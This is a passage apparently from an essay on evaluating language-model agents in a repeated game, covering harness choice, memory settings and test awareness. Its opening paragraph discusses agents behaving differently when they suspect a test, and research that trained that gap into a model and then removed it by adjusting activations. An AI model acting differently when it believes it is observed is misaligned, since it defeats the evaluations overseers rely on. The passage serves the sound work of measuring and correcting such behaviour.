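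One remedy is to make the game look like ordinary work, such as scheduling jobs on a shared server, and to run it both with and without a statement that it is a test. If the differences between the four conditions stay the same, being told about the test probably doesn't explain them, though the agent might suspect a test in both versions. A tester with access to the agent's activations can also adjust them to make it less aware that it is being tested. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This is encouraging, but the researchers had trained the difference into the model, and one that a model developed by itself might be harder to correct.

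### The software around the model

A language model agent also depends on its harness, the software that supplies instructions, runs tools and controls how much history the model receives. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set of programming tasks with one harness and 55.4% with another. *When Agents Fail* (2026) finds that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models.

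Some of these differences may be due to chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran seven models in three harnesses, mostly on programming tasks, and repeated some runs unchanged. On the hardest 45 tasks, switching the harness changed the result of about 13% of tasks, and so did running the same setup again. But some combinations of model and harness did differ. With one model, one harness scored 8 to 9 points below the other two, apparently because it did not continue responses that had been cut short. The same harness scored 14 points above one of them with another model. Liu and Han recommend reporting any harness difference next to the difference between two runs of the same setup. In the machine game, the tester should repeat all four conditions with the same harness before trying another.

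Memory settings need particular attention in a repeated game. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds its players could see from 0 to 80, and according to its subtitle, expanded recall erodes cooperative intent. In the machine game, an agent with too little memory can't recognise the copier. It has to see its own heavy move in one round and its partner's heavy move in the next, so it needs at least two rounds of history, including one in which it went heavy.

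How a tester should handle the harness depends on what the verdict is about. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, distinguish comparisons of models from comparisons of complete agents. A tester comparing models should give them all the same instructions, memory and tools, but can let each agent keep its own when comparing complete agents. Testing whether a result is robust means changing the harness in ways chosen beforehand.

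The distinction also affects how the three tests fit together, because a probe examines only the model, while the moves come from the model and harness together. Suppose the harness writes a summary after each round that describes the partner as a copier. The complete agent may then adapt perfectly even if the model couldn't have inferred the copying from the record of moves. To check whether the model can infer it, the tester can remove the summary and run the four conditions again.
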